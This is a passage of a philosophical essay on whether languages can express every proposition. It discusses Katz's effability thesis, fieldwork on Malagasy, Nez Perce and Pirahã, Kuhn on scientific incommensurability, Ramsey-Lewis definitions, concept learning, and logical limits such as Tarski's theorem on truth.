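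Enos suggests that Katz's assumptions support translatability better than effability. If all human beings inherit the same basic concepts and the same capacity for language, we might expect their languages to have the same expressive power, however great or small that power is. The linguists Anna Wierzbicka and Cliff Goddard defend a similar view, claiming that about 65 basic words have exact equivalents in every language and are enough to explain all other words. Enos reports that a survey by the linguists Kai von Fintel and Lisa Matthewson found no useful list of meanings for which every language has a word. This counts against Wierzbicka and Goddard but not directly against Katz, whose basic features did not need their own words.

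### The talking porpoise

Katz thought that effability also explained what is special about human language, and that the ability to form endlessly many sentences did not. Bees can vary their dances without limit, but the dances are always about food. Katz also imagined an ape that signs for fruit and is taught to repeat the sign once for each piece it wants, so that "want apple, apple" asks for two apples. The ape would have infinitely many sentences but could still say very little. A system with so narrow a range is plausibly not a language like ours. But a system can have a wide range without being able to express everything, so these examples do not support effability.

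Katz then asked his readers to imagine a porpoise that speaks fluent English. It might have a native language of its own, or English might be its first language. Katz proposed finding out by asking it to translate English sentences about all sorts of subjects into its own system of communication. If it could translate only a few, that system would not be a language like ours.

Enos objects that a porpoise might be a bad translator in a laboratory. He also points out that the test is circular as an argument for effability, because it compares the porpoise's system with English. A perfect score would show that the system can express every proposition only if we assume that English can. The test also doesn't check translation from the porpoise's system into English, where the porpoise could be like one of Williamson's Martians. It could pass Katz's test easily even if most of what porpoises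 tell one another had no English equivalent.

### English in the mouths of cleverer creatures

Katz defined propositions as all the thoughts that it is possible to think, whether or not human beings can think them. He held that creatures with greater cognitive powers than ours could use English or French to express propositions that no human being can grasp. So although Katz is often cited against inexpressible concepts, he accepted that some propositions may be beyond human understanding and denied only that they are inexpressible in English.

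If the creatures' English sentences used only familiar words but were too long for us to follow, like the explanation given to the child at the chessboard, there would be no complete gap. But the creatures might also need new words. Suppose some Martians settle in Ohio and speak English with 200 extra nouns that no human could ever understand. By Katz's rule about adding words, they are still speaking English, and English can express everything they say. But their human neighbours have a complete gap, because they could never learn to think with those nouns. So effability could be true of English even if every human who spoke it had complete gaps.

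If languages exist independently of their speakers, it is easier to accept that English includes sentences none of its human speakers could understand. Katz later came to think that languages do exist independently. In *Common Sense in Semantics*, he describes sentences as abstract objects and linguistics as a branch of mathematics, so that studying what people know about a language is as different from studying the language as psychology is from arithmetic. But this view weakens the biological argument, because if languages do not depend on human minds, the way those minds evolved gives us no reason to expect languages to express everything.

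Enos prefers Noam Chomsky's notion of a language as a computational system inside an individual speaker's mind. On that view, the Martians and their neighbours in Ohio have different but overlapping languages, and what the Martians can say shows nothing about the expressive power of their neighbours' language. The neighbours understand the same things whichever of the two notions of a language we choose.

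### Weaker claims

Katz said that Tarski, Frege and the American philosopher John Searle held versions of effability, and Enos adds that Sapir and Jakobson had similar views. Most of them claimed less than Katz did.

Searle's principle was that "whatever can be meant can be said". If someone asks whether you are going to the cinema and you answer "Yes", you mean that you are going, and you could have said so in full. Searle wanted to show that people leave things unsaid for convenience and not because they have to. The principle assumes that the speaker's language has the words she needs, so it does not show that every language has words for every subject. Enos doubts that people can make everything explicit even in simple cases. Someone who asks for a veggie burger does not want one that weighs a hundred pounds or arrives encased in concrete, and no sentence of finite length seems to rule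 out every such mishap.

Frege marvelled that we can use a few syllables to express even a thought that a human being is grasping for the first time. He explained this by saying that the parts of a sentence correspond to the parts of the thought it expresses, so we can build new sentences as we build new thoughts. His remark is about thoughts that human beings grasp, so it does not imply that English could express the thoughts of cleverer creatures, though Enos treats it as the same principle as Katz's.

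*Completeness and limitation of natural languages* likewise argues that people can talk about any domain of human experience, because words do not have to resemble what they stand for and can combine into expressions of any complexity. But it holds that words convey only discrete meanings and therefore cannot capture how a face looks or what a piece of music means. Katz could agree, since the sight of a face is neither true nor false and so is not a proposition. A harder case is a witness who believes that the thief looked like *that*, picturing a face she could recognise but not describe. Her belief is true or false, but it is hard to think of an English sentence that gives its full content.

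In 1924, Sapir argued against colleagues who ranked languages from primitive to advanced. He conceded that nobody could immediately translate Kant's *Critique of Pure Reason* into an Inuit language, but he attributed this to the speakers' culture rather than the form of their language. In his view, they had not yet taken an interest in forming abstract philosophical ideas, and if they came to need new words, they could borrow or invent them. An Inuit speaker may have no noun for causation but can turn a verb for causing into one, as English speakers do. Sapir claimed that every language can do all the work "that language is good for", which leaves open whether some experiences are beyond language altogether. In Katz's terms, he accepted something like translatability but not effability.

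Jakobson came closest to Katz. In 1959 he wrote that any existing language can convey all "cognitive experience", if necessary by using borrowed words, new coinages or roundabout phrases. Speakers of Chukchi, in north-eastern Siberia, called a screw a "rotating nail" and chalk "writing soap". Jakobson gave examples like these but no argument that every experience can be put into words, and he was presumably thinking of human experience. He concluded that languages differ in what they *must* convey and not in what they *may* convey, and he thought that translators have more trouble when a language forces them to be specific. Some languages, for example, have one form of the noun for exactly two brothers and another for more than two. A translator working from an English sentence that says a woman has brothers must either guess which form is right or write that she has "either two or more than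 two".

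## Do human languages differ in what they can express?

Linguists can test Jakobson's claim that languages differ only in what they must convey. Their results also matter for Katz's claims, since a single untranslatable sentence would refute both effability and translatability.

Whether a sentence has a translation depends on how much of its meaning a translation must keep. Most sentences *assert* some things and *presuppose* (take for granted) others. "Ann has stopped smoking" asserts that Ann does not smoke now and presupposes that she used to. Someone who knows that she never smoked will probably reply "Wait a minute, when did she smoke?" rather than "That's false." Katz requires a translation to assert what the original asserts and presuppose what it presupposes. Enos also considers a weaker principle, which lets a translation assert what the original presupposed.

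Enos ranks gaps by what it would take to fill them. Some need only a new noun or verb, others need a new grammatical word or ending, and the most serious need a change to the rules of grammar. Katz and Jakobson allowed translators to add nouns and verbs, but were less clear about the other two kinds of change.

### A table in Madagascar

Keenan based his case against Katz on about forty languages, including Malagasy, spoken in Madagascar. One of his examples is "The table under which John put the basket was damaged." Malagasy speakers can easily say that John put the basket under the table. But their grammar doesn't allow "under" in a clause that identifies the table by what John did with it. The only translation speakers naturally gave means "The table where John put the basket was damaged", which could be true if the basket was on top.

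A translator could use two statements, that John put the basket under a table and that this table was damaged. Keenan objects that this translation asserts what the English sentence presupposes. A translator could instead insert "he put it under it" as an aside. Keenan replies that Malagasy speakers do not interrupt themselves with asides, but Enos suspects this is a custom rather than a rule of grammar. Another problem is that, on the usual analysis, asides also assert their content.

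Katz never answered this example in print, but he did answer one from Hopi. In "John knows that he will win", "he" may be John or someone else. Hopi speakers mark the difference with a verb ending. For the Hopi sentence in which "he" is someone else, Katz proposed the English version "John knows some specific male other than himself will win." This makes clear that the winner is not John, but it loses the Hopi speaker's assumption that the listener knows who "he" is.

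Examples like these probably refute translatability as Katz defined it, but they do not refute the weaker principle. They also give little reason to think that Malagasy speakers cannot express the thought about the table. Those speakers can convey everything in it, though they have to present part of it as new information.

### More tea

Matthewson found a different problem with presuppositions in St'át'imcets, a Salish language of British Columbia. Enos reports hearing a host ask a visitor, who had just arrived and had drunk nothing, whether she would like some *more* tea. The visitor simply said yes. In another exchange, one speaker said that Lisa was *also* in jail, although nobody had mentioned anyone being in jail. The other asked what Lisa had done. English speakers would probably have asked who else was in jail.

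Matthewson thinks the St'át'imcets words do mean "more" and "also", because speakers who are asked directly say it would be wrong to offer "more" salmon to someone they know has had none. She does not think that her consultants, the native speakers who advised her, let false presuppositions pass just to be polite. They were older than the linguists, and older people in their community routinely correct younger ones. They also objected to other mistakes, such as a pronoun that referred to nobody in particular. According to UCL Linguistics Short Course's *Presuppositions session 5*, they did so even in sentences whose false presuppositions they let pass.

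Matthewson concludes that St'át'imcets speakers presuppose things without expecting their listeners to share the presupposition. As Griffin (2019) puts it, only the speaker needs to know the presupposed content. If so, St'át'imcets and English differ in when it is appropriate to use a sentence, but not obviously in what the sentence means. English speakers can also offer more tea, so this is weak evidence of a difference in expressive power. Matthewson and von Fintel based their argument against Katz on other features of Salish grammar.

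### "You don't have to"

Nez Perce, a language of the Columbia River plateau, poses a more serious problem, because the best available translations may not be true in all the same situations as the English. For *Modals Without Scales*, Deal (2011) worked with four of the roughly thirty remaining speakers between 2007 and 2010. She asked them to translate sentences in both directions and to judge whether particular sentences fit situations she described.

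The Nez Perce verb suffix *o'qa* seemed to mean both "can" and "should". When Deal imagined handing two blankets to a friend packing for a camping trip, speakers accepted both "You can take these two blankets" and "You should take these two blankets" as translations of the same sentence. Deal argues that the suffix only ever means "can", rather than being ambiguous. In English, "you can take these" suggests that you need not, since otherwise the speaker would have said "should" or "must". Nez Perce has no stronger suffix, so *o'qa* doesn't suggest this, and people can use it even when something is required.

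Deal tested the two explanations with negation. If *o'qa* could also mean "must", a negative sentence containing it could mean "You don't have to go." Speakers rejected that reading and said the sentence meant "You can't go." Similarly, when she tried to translate "If I have to call the doctor, I will", a speaker told her, "you're just saying that if I could call the doctor, I would."

An English speaker without the word "must" could say "It is possible for you not to go," which is equivalent to "You don't have to go." This does not work in Nez Perce, because the word for "not" comes before the verb and applies to everything after it, including any suffix on the verb. Speakers can therefore use the suffix *o'qa* to deny that you can go, but not to say that it is possible for you not to go.

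Deal's consultants paraphrased sentences with "have to" in several ways. For "They don't have to wait", one said "They won't wait." For "You don't have to remember it", another said "I'm not making you remember it." "If I have to go in, I will" became "If the rule says, Enter!, then I will enter." These paraphrases would work well enough in conversation, but they don't mean the same as the originals. For example, people who don't have to wait may wait anyway.

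Deal concluded that Katz's principle probably fails in its strongest form, but she does not discuss paraphrases that use a verb's opposite. Someone who doesn't have to go *can stay*, and someone who has to go in *can't stay outside*. Deal's examples include Nez Perce sentences that mean "We can't stay here" and "It can stay outside." Where a verb has an opposite, then, speakers may be able to say what someone has to do, or doesn't have to do, using only "can" and "not". Calling the doctor has no obvious opposite, so these paraphrases would cover only some cases.

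The gap also doesn't show that Nez Perce speakers lack the concept of necessity. They have a word for what must be true given the evidence. If they see old foundations in the grass, they can use it to say that there must have been a house there. They also have rules and can say what those rules require.

### All, most and one

In 2005, Daniel Everett made much broader claims about Pirahã, a language of the Brazilian Amazon. He said it had no number words and no quantifiers (words such as "all" and "most"). His literal translation of a sentence about eating most of the fish begins "My bigness ate at a bigness of fish".

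Enos and other critics doubt that this is how Pirahã speakers understand the sentence. Everett now translated *'ogi* as "big", but he had earlier translated it as "all". Wierzbicka compared the change to translating "understands" as "stands under". Everett replied that *'ogi* cannot mean "all", because speakers would agree with a sentence saying that *'ogi* the people had gone swimming, even in front of someone who had not gone. But English speakers also say that everyone in town is sick without meaning every single person. Enos adds that *'ogi* might mean "most". If Pirahã has no stronger word, speakers would then also use *'ogi* where English speakers say "all", just as Nez Perce speakers use a word meaning "can" where English speakers say "should". In that case, Pirahã might lack a word for "all" but would still have a quantifier.

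The evidence about numbers is better. Everett had once translated *hòi* as "one" and *hoì* as "two". In 2008 Michael Frank, Everett and two colleagues showed Pirahã speakers a growing collection of objects and asked how many there were. Everyone said *hòi* for one object and *hoì* for two, and for larger numbers they said either *hoì* or *baágiso*, "many". The experimenters then started with ten objects and removed them one at a time. This time some people said *hòi* when six objects were left, and everyone used it for two or three.

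If *hòi* only ever meant "one", nobody should have used it for six objects. It may mean something like "a small amount", where what counts as small would depend on what the speaker had just seen. Enos thinks it could still mean "one" in some uses, and notes that the experimenters did not explain why the two orders gave different results.

This experiment tested people's words rather than their concepts. People with no word for seven might still be able to tell whether there are as many nuts as bowls by putting one nut in each bowl. Even that would not show that they had the concept of seven, because pairing requires only the idea of one for each. But people whose language lacks number words can learn them from another language. Pirahã children who grow up among other Brazilians learn ordinary Portuguese, and government schools have begun to teach mathematics in the Pirahã area. Speakers of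 Warlpiri, an Australian language that also had no number words, adopted the English ones over several decades.

### Looking for a translation and not finding one

Keenan admitted that he could almost never rule out a translation that nobody had thought of. Every language has infinitely many sentences, and a field linguist hears only what a few people come up with on the spot. A grammatical rule that blocks the obvious translation, as in Nez Perce, is better evidence than a failed search, but it rules out only the translations that would break it.

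Reports that a language lacks a word can also be wrong. Enos says that Gitksan, another language of British Columbia, has no word for the kind of necessity that Nez Perce also lacks a word for. But Matthewson (2024) lists one, *sgi*, and cites descriptions of it from 1986 and 2013. She gives its meaning as "(weak) necessity", so it may be closer to "should" than to "must".

Linguists can also miss gaps that do exist. Deal argues in *Reasoning about equivalence in semantic fieldwork* (2014) that linguists should not always assume that a translation means the same as the original. A helpful speaker who has no exact equivalent will offer the closest one, and neither the speaker nor the linguist may notice the difference. Untranslatable sentences could therefore be more common than the published cases suggest. Dieuleveut et al. (2021) mention several other languages in which one word expresses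 both possibility and necessity, though this creates a gap like the Nez Perce one only if the grammar also blocks the paraphrases. There are about 7,000 living languages, and linguists have looked closely for gaps between very few pairs of them.

By 2014 Deal had also softened her conclusion. In 2011 she had called her work and that of others an "unambiguous assault" on Jakobson's view. According to Enos, she now held that such studies record what certain speakers did at a certain time, and that speakers with enough time will find a way to express any meaning, changing their language if necessary. She therefore considered her results compatible with what Jakobson had meant, though this reading makes his view much harder to refute.

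### Which sentences belong to a language?

Enos concludes that Katz and his critics were asking a question with no definite answer. They treated a language as a public object that many people share, but nobody can say exactly which sentences a language contains. For example, it is unclear whether a Malagasy speaker who broke with custom and inserted an aside about the basket would still be speaking a sentence of Malagasy, or whether Warlpiri had numbers while its speakers were still adopting them. We cannot draw the boundaries by asking who understands whom, either. Italians understand French speakers well, and Spaniards understand Italians well, but Spaniards understand only a little French.

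Enos would rather compare languages in Chomsky's sense, as systems in individual minds. These differ in which structures they produce, and linguists can investigate how those differences affect the ways people convey meaning. Enos accepts that the original question about expressive power then no longer arises.

Public languages are vague, so we should not expect a definite answer about every sentence. But whether there are complete gaps does not depend on exactly what counts as Malagasy, because that question is about what people could learn.

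None of the gaps in these field studies is complete, because in each case somebody understood both sides. Deal's consultants, for example, spoke both English and Nez Perce. They understood "You don't have to remember it", so they knew the proposed translation was wrong. But all the speakers had human minds, so the studies provide almost no evidence about whether a non-human mind could have concepts that we could never learn.

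They are more useful as a guide to interviewing one. If Williamson's Martians translated their remarks into fluent English, we would not know whether the translations were exact or only the closest English allows. Deal told the two apart by describing situations in which an approximate translation would be false and asking whether the original sentence still fitted. We could ask the Martians the same kind of question, as long as we could describe the situations.

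## Do later scientific concepts refute universality?

In 1300, nobody could have said in English that neutrinos have spin. Neutrinos are particles that pass through ordinary matter almost without trace, and spin is a property that physicists describe with mathematics nobody had in the Middle Ages. So it seems that medieval English could not express this proposition, in which case the language was not universal. Physicists in 2700 may find our language just as inadequate.

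Kuhn thought that the history of science was full of such cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories*, he came to explain incommensurability as a kind of ineffability. Scientists can make and understand certain statements only after a particular theory is introduced, and those statements are nonsense in the older vocabulary. Kindi explains in *A Reconsideration of the Relation Between Kuhnian Incommensurability and Translation* (2017) that Kuhn thought what people can say, rather than what is true, varies from one language to another. A medieval listener would not have called the sentence about neutrinos false, because she would not have understood it.

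### Neutrinos in the jungle language

Quine asked who would try to translate "Neutrinos lack mass" into the "jungle language" of his "gavagai" thought experiment. (Physicists have since found that neutrinos have a little mass.) He expected a translator to coin words or distort old ones, and to plead that the speakers lacked the concepts and knew too little physics. Quine accepted this excuse, but he denied that the sentence has a meaning, independent of any language, that English speakers have captured and the jungle speakers have not. In his view, the further a sentence is from anything people can observe, the less their behaviour determines what counts as a correct translation of it.

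Quine, then, did not regard the example as a proposition that the jungle language fails to express. Katz, unlike Quine, believed in propositions, so he had to explain how the jungle language could express this one. He answered that the language had only a temporary gap in its vocabulary, which its speakers could fill without changing languages.

Quine had argued that a sentence has many equally good translations. In *Dubbing and Redubbing*, Kuhn replied that most of Quine's arguments support just as well the conclusion that "there are often none at all". Quine had to give up either the traditional notion of meaning or universality, the assumption that any language can express whatever another can. Kuhn thought that Quine gave up the notion of meaning only because he took universality for granted, and Kuhn preferred to give up universality instead.

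Katz's answer can mean two things. The speakers might define "neutrino" in words they already have, which Pruss would call a weak extension. Their language would then have had only a word gap, since it could express the proposition all along. Or they might need experiments and samples to learn the word. Their language would then have had a definition gap, and it was universal only if we follow Tarski in counting words its speakers have yet to adopt.

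*Words, Propositions, Reference and Meaning* argues that a missing word can always be coined and defined in existing words, and that if the definition covers too much or too little, people can extend it until it is as close as they like. But effability requires an exact equivalent, so a defender of universality needs a way to define scientific terms exactly.

### Defining "gene" by its role

David Lewis published such a method in 1970, developing an idea that the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey had in the 1920s. It defines a new term by the role that a theory gives to the thing it names. Gregor Mendel's explanation of flower colour in peas, from the 1860s, is a good example, because biologists did not coin the word "gene" until 1909. In modern words, the theory is:

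- Every pea plant has two genes for flower colour, one from each parent.
- A plant passes on one of its two genes to each of its offspring, with an equal chance of either.
- The genes are of two kinds, *P* and *W*. A plant with at least one *P* gene has purple flowers, and a plant with two *W* genes has white ones.

The new terms are "gene", "*P* gene" and "*W* gene". The other words, such as "parent", "purple" and "two", are old. If we join the three statements with "and", we get one long sentence, which we can write as *T*(gene, *P* gene, *W* gene).

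Ramsey replaces the new terms with variables and says that there are *x*, *y* and *z* such that *T*(*x*, *y*, *z*). In English, this begins "There are things of some sort, which come in two kinds, and every pea plant has two of them, one from each parent". This sentence has no new terms but has the same consequences for flowers. If we cross two plants that each have one thing of each kind, then on average a quarter of the offspring get the purple kind from both parents, half get one of each, and a quarter get the white kind from both. There should therefore be three purple plants for every white one, and Mendel counted 705 purple and 224 white.

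Lewis then turned the role into a definition. Genes, *P* genes and *W* genes are the *x*, *y* and *z* for which *T*(*x*, *y*, *z*) is true, provided that exactly one choice of *x*, *y* and *z* makes it true. The method defines all the new terms at once, so it doesn't matter that we explain "*P* gene" using "gene".

English speakers in 1300 had words for peas, parents, colours and numbers, and they could have explained "equal chance" with dice. So medieval English could probably express this much genetics, although it had a word gap and nobody had any reason to say it. Wolfgang Pauli introduced the neutrino in a similar way in 1930, when he proposed an unseen particle that carries off the energy missing from certain radioactive decays. A medieval speaker would also have needed definitions of "energy" and "radioactive decay", but perhaps a teacher could have supplied those in the same way.

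### When a role is not enough

Lewis's definition fails if more than one thing fills the role. Like genes, chromosomes, the threadlike bodies in cells that carry genes, come in pairs, one from each parent, and a plant passes on roughly one of each pair. So a whole chromosome fills the role in Mendel's theory of flower colour almost as well as a gene. Biologists can exclude chromosomes by adding that the two members of a pair sometimes exchange pieces, so a plant can inherit one trait without another that usually goes with it.

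Sometimes no further law would help. For example, the basic laws of electric charge remain true if we swap "positive" and "negative", since like charges repel and unlike charges attract whichever we call positive. To say which charge is positive, physicists have to mention a sample, such as the charge on glass rubbed with silk. Medieval English had words for glass, silk and rubbing, so its speakers could still have defined "positive". But if people can pick out a sample only by pointing, they cannot define the term in old words and need a strong extension.

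Missing mathematics is a greater obstacle, because Lewis's method eliminates only a theory's new terms, and speakers must already understand the rest. Physicists describe a neutrino's spin using complex numbers, which involve the square root of minus one, and nobody in Europe calculated with that before the sixteenth century. A teacher in 1300 could have defined some of this mathematics step by step, for instance by treating a complex number as a pair of ordinary numbers with special rules for addition and multiplication. But modern mathematicians build on the notion of a set, including infinite sets and sets of sets, and Soames counted the terms of set theory among those that the rest of English cannot define.

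We could try to define the mathematical terms by their roles too, but too many things would fill those roles. For example, any endless series with a first member and no repetitions can play the role of the whole numbers. So medieval English probably did have a definition gap for "Neutrinos have spin", mainly because of "spin".

### How students learn "force"

Kuhn thought that definitions play a negligible part in teaching scientific terms. Students learn "force" in Newton's sense from examples, and only after they have the mathematics to describe how bodies speed up and slow down. They also have to unlearn the view, held by children and followers of Aristotle, that a thrown stone is moving under a force and a falling stone is not. For Newton, both stones are, and the only motion without a force is motion in a straight line at constant speed, which people could observe directly only in interplanetary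 space. Kuhn remembered a lecturer who slid a block of ice across a sheet of glass to get the idea across.

He also allowed that a teacher may describe the examples instead of showing them, mostly in familiar words but with the new terms "here and there". Lewis's method can use such descriptions, replacing the new terms with variables. So a definition of "force" may still be possible, even though students do not learn the term from one.

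Kuhn's account of "mass" and "weight" raises a better objection. Some students learn that force equals mass times acceleration as a stipulation about what "mass" means, and then learn the law of gravity as a discovery. Others could learn the two laws the other way around. The two groups would agree about every ordinary case. But if astronomers found that the moon was not moving as Newton's theory predicts, the first group could revise the law of gravity but not the law about acceleration, and the second group could do the reverse. So it is unclear which laws belong in the definition of "mass". If we include them all, any change to the theory changes what the word means. This is a reason to doubt that Lewis's definitions capture exactly what scientists mean, but not a reason to think that old words could never do so.

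### Can we still say what Priestley said?

If later languages can express things that earlier ones couldn't, perhaps the reverse is also true. Kuhn (1983), in *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability*, recalled that he and Feyerabend had both claimed that after such changes, neither theory had enough vocabulary to define every term of its rival. His best-known example is phlogiston. Many eighteenth-century chemists believed that burning bodies give off this substance, and that metals resemble one another because they all contain it. In 1774, Joseph Priestley made a gas, now called oxygen, in which candles burned unusually well. He thought it could absorb so much phlogiston because it contained so little, so he called it "dephlogisticated air".

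The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in 1978 that historians can translate Priestley one use at a time. When Priestley reported breathing dephlogisticated air, he was referring to oxygen, the gas he had breathed, but when he was thinking of it as air without phlogiston, he was referring to nothing, because phlogiston does not exist. A historian can therefore write "oxygen" in some places and describe Priestley's mistaken idea in others. One difficulty is deciding which translation each use needs. If Priestley had said that the gas he breathed was air without phlogiston, a single phrase would have both referred to oxygen and expressed his mistaken idea.

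Kuhn replied that this is interpretation, not translation. In *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability*, he holds that interpreting an old theory in a later language is possible and essential, but that translating it is neither. He also criticises both Kitcher and Quine for requiring a translation to preserve only reference. His reason, quoted in Sankey's *Kuhn's Changing Concept of Incommensurability* (1993), is that modern chemists can say how Priestley's contemporaries picked out phlogiston only by using other old terms, such as "principle" and "element", which also have no modern equivalents. A student has to learn the whole set together. Kindi explains that a historian who replaces these terms one at a time loses the connections between them.

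Kuhn is right that a text that switches between "oxygen" and other phrases would hide Priestley's belief that he was talking about one thing throughout. But terms that people must learn together can still be defined, because Lewis's method defines whole sets of terms at once. We could say that there were supposed to be certain basic ingredients, that some of them gave bodies their characteristic qualities, and that one of these made things burn and left them as they burned. Nothing fills that role, but we can understand the description, just as we can understand a description of a unicorn. If a fuller version captured everything that Priestley's contemporaries meant, modern English would have only word gaps here.

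Sankey makes the related point that a change in word meanings is not enough to make translation fail. If English speakers swapped the meanings of "left" and "right", they could still say everything they can say now. To show that translation fails, Kuhn needs a meaning that no combination of modern words expresses, and he does not quite establish that "phlogiston" has such a meaning.

Many philosophers think a scientific term keeps part of its meaning if scientists keep using it to refer to the same things. On causal theories of reference, a word can go on naming what its first users applied it to. According to McDowell (2025), these theories are therefore usually thought to rule out incommensurability. Kuhn objected that even the reference of "water" has shifted. In 1750, chemists thought that water was essentially liquid, whereas H₂O can also be ice or steam. But he conceded that modern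 chemists can still pick out what "water" referred to in 1750, by describing it as H₂O particles that are packed closely together and moving rapidly.

### Is universality empty?

Even if medieval English could not define "spin", defenders of universality can reply that the language could have grown to include it. Sankey calls universality trivial if a language may grow without limit, but he adds that the vocabulary of a single theory cannot grow this way. Nobody can introduce a term into a theory as the name of something the theory rules out. For example, a chemist who believed that burning bodies only give things off could not have added a name for a gas they take in without changing the theory. So a theory's vocabulary can have limits even if English, which people can use to state any number of theories, has none.

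Kuhn thought such additions were "peculiar" even in English. He compared them to the philosophers' word "grue", which on one definition applies to things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. We can discuss grue emeralds, but we cannot also use the word to predict the colour of the next emerald. Similarly, historians can use "phlogiston" but must keep it apart from the chemistry they believe. This is true, but it limits what a person can consistently believe, not what she can express. A historian who writes that Priestley believed in phlogiston uses the old word without accepting the old theory.

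Universality is trivial if we follow Katz and count words that no speaker could learn, because no discovery could then refute it. If we count only words that speakers could learn, a complete gap would refute it. Kuhn accepted universality in this second sense, at least for human languages. He thought that with enough imagination and effort, a speaker of one language can understand anything people can say in another, and that philosophers had confused this with the claim that everything can be translated.

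Kuhn's claim is about people rather than their languages. By this standard, a language of fifty words would be as universal as English if its speakers were as good at learning. The evidence that people in 1300 could have learned modern physics is also about people. Their brains were like ours, and a baby from a medieval village who grew up today could presumably become a physicist.

### Can learning add basic concepts?

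Fodor would have questioned whether learning can extend what anyone can think. In *The Language of Thought* (1975), he argued that people learn a concept by forming and testing hypotheses. If an experimenter uses the made-up word "blick" only for red squares, a learner guesses what the word means until she arrives at "something is blick if and only if it is red and square". To make that guess, she must already have the concepts of red and square. She has learned a new word, but she could think about red squares before she learned it. Fodor concluded that learning can combine basic concepts but cannot add new ones.

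Fodor concluded that basic concepts are innate. Experience may trigger a basic concept, as seeing a moving object can trigger a duckling to follow it, but the concept is not learned from evidence. He also doubted that most words have definitions, so he counted a great many concepts as basic, notoriously including the concept of a carburettor.

The psychologist Susan Carey argued in *The Origin of Concepts* (2009) that children do learn basic concepts, including number. Infants can keep track of three or four objects and roughly compare larger quantities, but neither ability lets them think of exactly seven things. Two-year-olds can often recite "one, two, three, four" without knowing what most of the words mean. If an experimenter asks for one toy, they hand over one, but if she asks for three, they may grab a handful. Over the next year or two they learn "two", then "three" and perhaps "four".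 Then they realise that each word in the list stands for one more than the word before, and they can use "seven" correctly. Carey calls this process *bootstrapping*, in which children first learn the words as placeholders, related only to one another, and give them meanings later. She thinks that scientists such as Kepler did something similar.

Fodor's followers reply that a child who realises that each number word stands for one more than the word before it must already be able to think "one more" about any number, and so already has the concept she is supposed to be learning. Carey can answer that the child may at first understand "one more" only for very small collections. But how the child then extends the idea to every number without first thinking of every number is still in dispute.

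On either view, medieval people could have grasped "spin", whether lessons would have triggered the concept or built it. The views differ more about concepts that no human has yet acquired. If Fodor is right, people could never learn a concept outside their innate stock and the combinations they can make from it, so a mind with a different stock could easily have concepts that we cannot acquire. If Carey is right, people can add to their stock, but each addition starts from something they can already do, and a series of such steps may not lead to every possible concept.

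The history of science therefore shows that definition gaps exist, though fewer than the objection assumes, because we can define many new terms in old words by describing their roles. These gaps refute the claim that a language, as it stands at a given time, can express everything, but they do not refute Katz, who allowed languages to grow. The history of science does not show a complete gap, since at least one scientist came to grasp each concept in it. If understanding some part of nature required a concept that nobody could learn, historians would find only an unsolved problem, which they could not distinguish from one that needed another century of work.

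## What does logic prove about the limits of expression?

Field linguists and historians can rarely prove that a language cannot express something. But logicians stipulate which symbols a formal language has and what the symbols mean, so they can sometimes prove that none of its infinitely many sentences expresses a particular thing.

Enos gives some simple examples from propositional logic, which uses words such as "and" and "not" to build sentences from simpler ones. A language with only these two words has no word for "or", but it can express "*p* or *q*" as "not both not-*p* and not-*q*", so this is just a word gap. In a language whose only connective means "neither... nor", the shortest way Enos gives to say "if *p* then *q*" uses *p* four times and *q* twice, but the language can still express it. A language with only "and", however, cannot express "not *p*". When *p*, *q* and all the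 other basic sentences are true, anything we build from them with "and" is also true, whereas "not *p*" is false.

### Defining "even"

Suppose a language for discussing the integers (the positive and negative whole numbers and zero) has only variables, "equals", "less than", and the logical words "not", "and", "every" and "some". Its speakers can define "*y* comes immediately after *x*" as "*x* is less than *y* and no integer lies between them". But we can prove that they cannot define "*x* is even".

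A language that can describe only how integers are ordered cannot define "even". Adding one to every integer preserves their order, just as 3 is less than 8 and 4 is less than 9. It also leaves out no integer, because there is no first one. If a formula is true of 2, it must therefore also be true of 3, since any integer *y* that stands in the required order to 2 can be replaced by *y* + 1, which stands in the same order to 3. But a definition of "even" would have to be true of 2 and false of 3.

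Every formula about a single integer is true of all integers or of none, so the speakers cannot single out the number 7 either. Unlimited time and memory would not help, because the same argument applies to infinitely long formulas.

If we add "plus" to the language, we can define "*x* is even" as "there is some *y* such that *y* + *y* = *x*". The proof that "even" is undefinable no longer works, because adding one to every integer does not preserve sums. For example, it turns the true equation 2 + 2 = 4 into the false equation 3 + 3 = 5. The original language therefore had a definition gap. No teacher could have defined "plus" in terms of "less than", since "even" would then have been definable in the original language.

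If we add only a name for zero instead of "plus", speakers can now define each integer by counting from zero, but still no finite formula defines "even". An infinitely long formula would define it: "*x* is zero, or two above zero, or two below zero, or four above zero", and so on. As with the grains of sand, speakers with unlimited time could express "even".

Enos also discusses modal logic, which adds "possibly" and "necessarily" to propositional logic. Logicians interpret these words using possible worlds, some of which are accessible from others. "Possibly *p*" is true at a world if *p* is true at some world accessible from it. Every modal sentence can be translated into first-order logic, where sentences can refer to worlds directly, but no modal sentence expresses that a world is accessible from itself. The same modal sentences are true at a world with access only to itself and at the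 first world in an endless chain of exactly similar worlds, each with access only to the next.

These proofs work because we know exactly what the languages contain, and nobody knows that about English. We also used the words "even" and "plus" to show that the first language could not define "even". Its own speakers could not have stated what they were missing. If English lacked a concept in the same way, Williamson's Martians might be able to prove it, but probably only in their own language.

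The proofs also depend on what counts as a translation. Enos reports the logician Alexander Kocurek's warning that a contorted enough pairing of sentences can translate first-order logic into propositional logic, if a translation only has to preserve which sentences follow from which. Such a pairing might match "Everything is red" with a combination of sentence letters that has nothing to do with colour, so it would not preserve what the sentences are about.

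### The liar and the truth predicate

Tarski proved a limit on what languages can say about truth. It comes from the liar paradox, which concerns the sentence "This sentence is not true." Eklund (2000) sets out the reasoning in *Paradoxes and the Foundations of Semantics and Metaphysics*. If the sentence is not true, then things are as it describes, so it is true. That is a contradiction, so the sentence must be true. But if it is true, then things are as it describes, so it is not true.

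Banning the phrase "this sentence" would not solve the problem. Quine pointed out that we can get the same result by writing a phrase after its own quotation:

"Yields a falsehood when appended to its own quotation" yields a falsehood when appended to its own quotation.

The subject of this sentence is a phrase, and the sentence means that writing that phrase after its own quotation produces a falsehood. Doing so produces the same sentence, so it is true if and only if it is false.

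Tarski's theorem applies this idea to arithmetic. We can give every expression of a language a code number, so that facts about expressions become facts about numbers. If the language has addition and multiplication, it can describe operations such as appending a phrase to its own quotation. So for any property of numbers the language can define, it has a sentence that is true if and only if its own code number has that property. Suppose the language could define the property of being the code number of a true sentence. Then it could also define the property of not being the code number of a true sentence, and would have a sentence that is true if and only if it is not true. If ordinary logic holds, no consistent language has such a sentence, so the language cannot define its own truth predicate.

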